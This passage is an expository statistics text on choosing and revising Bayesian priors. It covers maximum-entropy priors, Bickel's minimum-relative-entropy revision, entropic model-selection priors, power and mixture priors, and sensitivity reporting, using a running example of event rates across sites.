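*Sourcerer* (Vetter, Moss and colleagues, 2024) uses entropy in this way for scientific simulators. The method looks for the most spread-out distribution of parameters whose simulated results match the observations. In a robot-arm problem, a classifier distinguished simulations from data with 51% accuracy, close to chance. Without the entropy term, the match was just as good, but the entropy of the estimated prior fell from 3.75 to 1.59. A competing method based on marginal likelihood produced a prior with an entropy of 0.82 and a worse match, with 60% classifier accuracy.

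Vetter and colleagues found that the entropy term made little difference in a model of an epidemic, possibly because only one prior fits the data. They also found that too much weight on entropy quickly ruins the match to the observed distribution. Users of the method must still choose that weight, a measure of mismatch and a scale for the parameters, and these choices can affect the result. However, matching the observed distribution constrains the entropy rule with more than a single average.

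### Revising a prior that fails a check

A failed check does not determine which prior to use instead. Bickel (2015), in *Bayesian revision of a prior given prior-data conflict*, chooses the prior with the lowest relative entropy to the original among those that would pass.

In Bickel's example, ten measurements have an unknown mean θ and a variance of 1. The initial prior for θ is normal, with mean 3.5 and variance 1/5. The alternative priors have the same variance but different means, so the nearest adequate prior is the one whose mean has moved just far enough to pass the adequacy check. The table shows the prior mean after revision.

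| Average of the ten measurements | p-value of the initial prior | 1% threshold | 5% threshold | Random threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.36 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.67 |
| 4.8 | 0.02 | 3.50 | 3.73 | 4.37 |
| 5.0 | 0.006 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 4.56 |

A fixed threshold treats a prior that barely fails quite differently from one that barely passes. The method in the last column avoids this by averaging over every threshold from 0 to 1. It also moves the prior a little when the p-value is 0.36, so it no longer repairs only priors that have failed. Maximum marginal likelihood would move the prior mean all the way to the average of the measurements.

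For the five sites, a registry mean of 1 fails the test at the 5% level. The nearest exponential prior that passes has a mean of about 1.39. Using it raises the estimate for the site with seven events from 4 to 4.65, so most of the registry's influence remains.

Bickel justifies the rule with the same kind of limit theorem that Skyrms used. One imagines drawing a long sequence of parameter values from the initial prior, then conditions on their frequencies forming an adequate prior. Because the values are imaginary, the sequence can grow without new data. The method leaves an already adequate prior unchanged, always produces an adequate prior, and gives the same answer whether the revision comes before or after conditioning on the data.

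Common ways of combining experts' opinions lack some of these properties. Suppose two experts each give the first of three possibilities a probability of 1/3. One gives the remaining 2/3 to the second, and the other gives it to the third. Multiplying their probabilities and rescaling makes the first possibility certain, although neither expert thought it likely.

The limit theorem does not make the method fully Bayesian in practice. Bickel would ideally check the prior and update it with different data, but considers this often unfeasible. When the same data are used for both, the set of adequate priors depends on data that later enter the likelihood. There is also no reason to believe that the error in a registry with the wrong mean equals the smallest correction that passes a 5% test. If its sites record events differently, the registry may be irrelevant. Minimum relative entropy is better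 suited to cases where the original prior has good support and the check shows only that it was too confident.

Another option is to plan for a conflict between the prior and the data. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes setting up a hierarchy of priors before seeing the data and moving up it until the conflict disappears. It also points out that the prior may not need revising if the data overwhelm it.

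### A single small data set

One site's count gives almost no information about how rates vary across sites, so maximum marginal likelihood is a poor way to choose the site's prior. Setting m to 7 after seeing seven events adds no information about the site. Averaging over m, with the same flat prior on B, gives an estimate of 6.4, but much of the shrinkage comes from that prior.

Under the maximum-entropy justification, a person should write down only the constraints they are prepared to defend. The resulting prior is a useful starting point, but it may leave out relevant knowledge. Timm (2025), in *Kangaroos, Foster's, and E.T. Jaynes*, recommends working out what the maximum-entropy prior implies and then adding information to it. For instance, an exponential prior with mean 3 has its highest density at a rate of zero and puts about 10% probability on rates below 0.32. Someone who knows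 that every site of this kind has regular events should use a prior whose density falls to zero as the rate approaches zero.

With a single data set, it is also easy to invent a hypothesis that fits perfectly. *Entropic Priors and Bayesian Model Selection* (Brewer and Francis, 2009) discusses a lottery with a million tickets. After ticket 263,878 wins, someone proposes that the organisers rigged the draw for that ticket. The result is a million times as probable under this hypothesis as under a fair draw.

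Jaynes answered that there had been a million such hypotheses before the draw, one for each ticket. If fraud as a whole had a probability of 1/2, each hypothesis had a probability of one in two million. Learning the winning number then leaves the probability of fraud at 1/2.

Brewer and Francis reach the same answer without listing the other hypotheses. They multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by e^(−D), where D is the relative entropy of its predictions to what people expected before considering the hypotheses. For the rigged draw, this factor is one in a million, which exactly cancels the gain in likelihood. The correction depends on stating those expectations honestly. If someone had named the ticket before the draw, the expectations should have included that prediction, and the same penalty would be unfair.

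### Many similar groups

When there are many groups, the case for maximum marginal likelihood is strong, because the data show the distribution the prior is supposed to describe. If 100 sites average three events, the hierarchical estimate for a site with seven events is 5.99, with a standard deviation of 2.13, almost the same as with m fixed at 3. With only five sites, averaging over m is easy and avoids treating the sites' average as exact.

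The shape of the prior then becomes the main concern. *Poisson empirical Bayes estimation of sums of random variables via minimum-distance methods* (2026) notes that a parametric prior may be sensitive to a wrong choice of family, a problem that a nonparametric prior avoids. Having more sites also makes the shape testable. If 100 sites reported the same five counts in equal proportions, the data would be nearly 90,000 times as probable under the exponential prior as under the prior based on the Jeffreys measure, compared with 1.8 times for the five counts alone. Marginal likelihood can thus provide evidence about a reference measure, which users of the maximum-entropy rule have to assume.

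Having many groups does not make them similar. If two of the sites are intensive care units, giving them the same prior as ordinary wards discards relevant information. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) makes this point about groups of patients. If a cancer drug targets a particular molecule, the prior should not treat the drug's effects in patients with and without that molecule as interchangeable. The analysis can include the known difference and apply a common prior to the remaining differences.

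### Reliable outside averages

Maximum entropy is most useful when an average comes from a large, relevant source and nobody has the individual records. Forecasters use a version of it called entropic tilting, which finds the distribution closest to an existing forecast that matches an outside mean. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) describes its growing use in economics and finance.

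*Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) argues that imposing an outside value is often a decision rather than an inference, because the value did not come from the forecaster's model. Such a decision can discard evidence. In the example of the sites, tilting an exponential prior with mean 3 to match a registry mean of 1 produces exactly the exponential prior with mean 1, so everything learned about the scale from the five counts is lost.

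If the registry's size is known, its data can enter the hierarchical analysis instead. Suppose it covers 20 sites with 20 events in total. A power prior raises the likelihood of these outside data to a power between 0 and 1, so that each registry site counts for less than a site in the study. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) varies this weight from 0.25 to 1. Doing the same here gives the following estimates for the site with seven events:

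| Weight on the registry | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 5.82 | 5.25 | 4.95 | 4.77 | 4.65 |

The weight given to the registry data should reflect how relevant they are, which neither entropy nor the registry's sample size can determine. The FDA gives the example of a trial in children that uses results from adults. If the adult results were not discounted, they could meet the usual criteria for success before the trial had treated any children.

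A mixture prior makes the discount depend on the data. Suppose the mixture puts probability 0.9 on an exponential prior with the registry mean of 1, and 0.1 on one with a mean of 10. A site with one event has an estimate of 1.03, close to the 1.00 under the registry prior alone. Seven events reduce the weight on the registry prior from 0.9 to 0.43 and give an estimate of 5.87. The mixture protects against a mistaken registry, but the estimate also depends on the initial weight and the broader prior.

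### What to report about sensitivity

The FDA recommends reporting the reasons for a prior, any outside data behind it, its influence, the results of checks for conflict, and the conclusions under reasonable alternatives. One measure of influence is the effective sample size, the amount of data that carries as much information as the prior. For the exponential prior with mean 1, this is one full period of observation, as much as the site's own data. For the exponential prior with mean 3, it is a third of a period.

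A quick sensitivity test is to raise the prior to a power and rescale it. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) used this test in a study of young psychiatric patients with autism. With the model fitted to each patient separately, the results for patients with few or no episodes were highly sensitive to the prior.

Raising an exponential prior to the power δ divides its mean by δ. If the prior mean is 3, a power of 1/2 gives an estimate of 6.86 for the site with seven events, and a power of 2 gives 4.80. This tests sensitivity to the prior's scale, but the resulting priors are all still exponential, so a report should also include a prior with a different shape.

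The report should calculate the quantity that someone will act on under each of these alternatives. Suppose the study's managers investigate any site whose rate is more likely than not to exceed five events per period. For the site with seven events, the probability that the rate exceeds five is 0.65 under the exponential prior with mean 3 and 0.55 under the prior proportional to θe^(−2θ/3), so they would investigate in both cases. Under the exponential prior with the registry mean of 1, the probability is 0.22, so they would not investigate.
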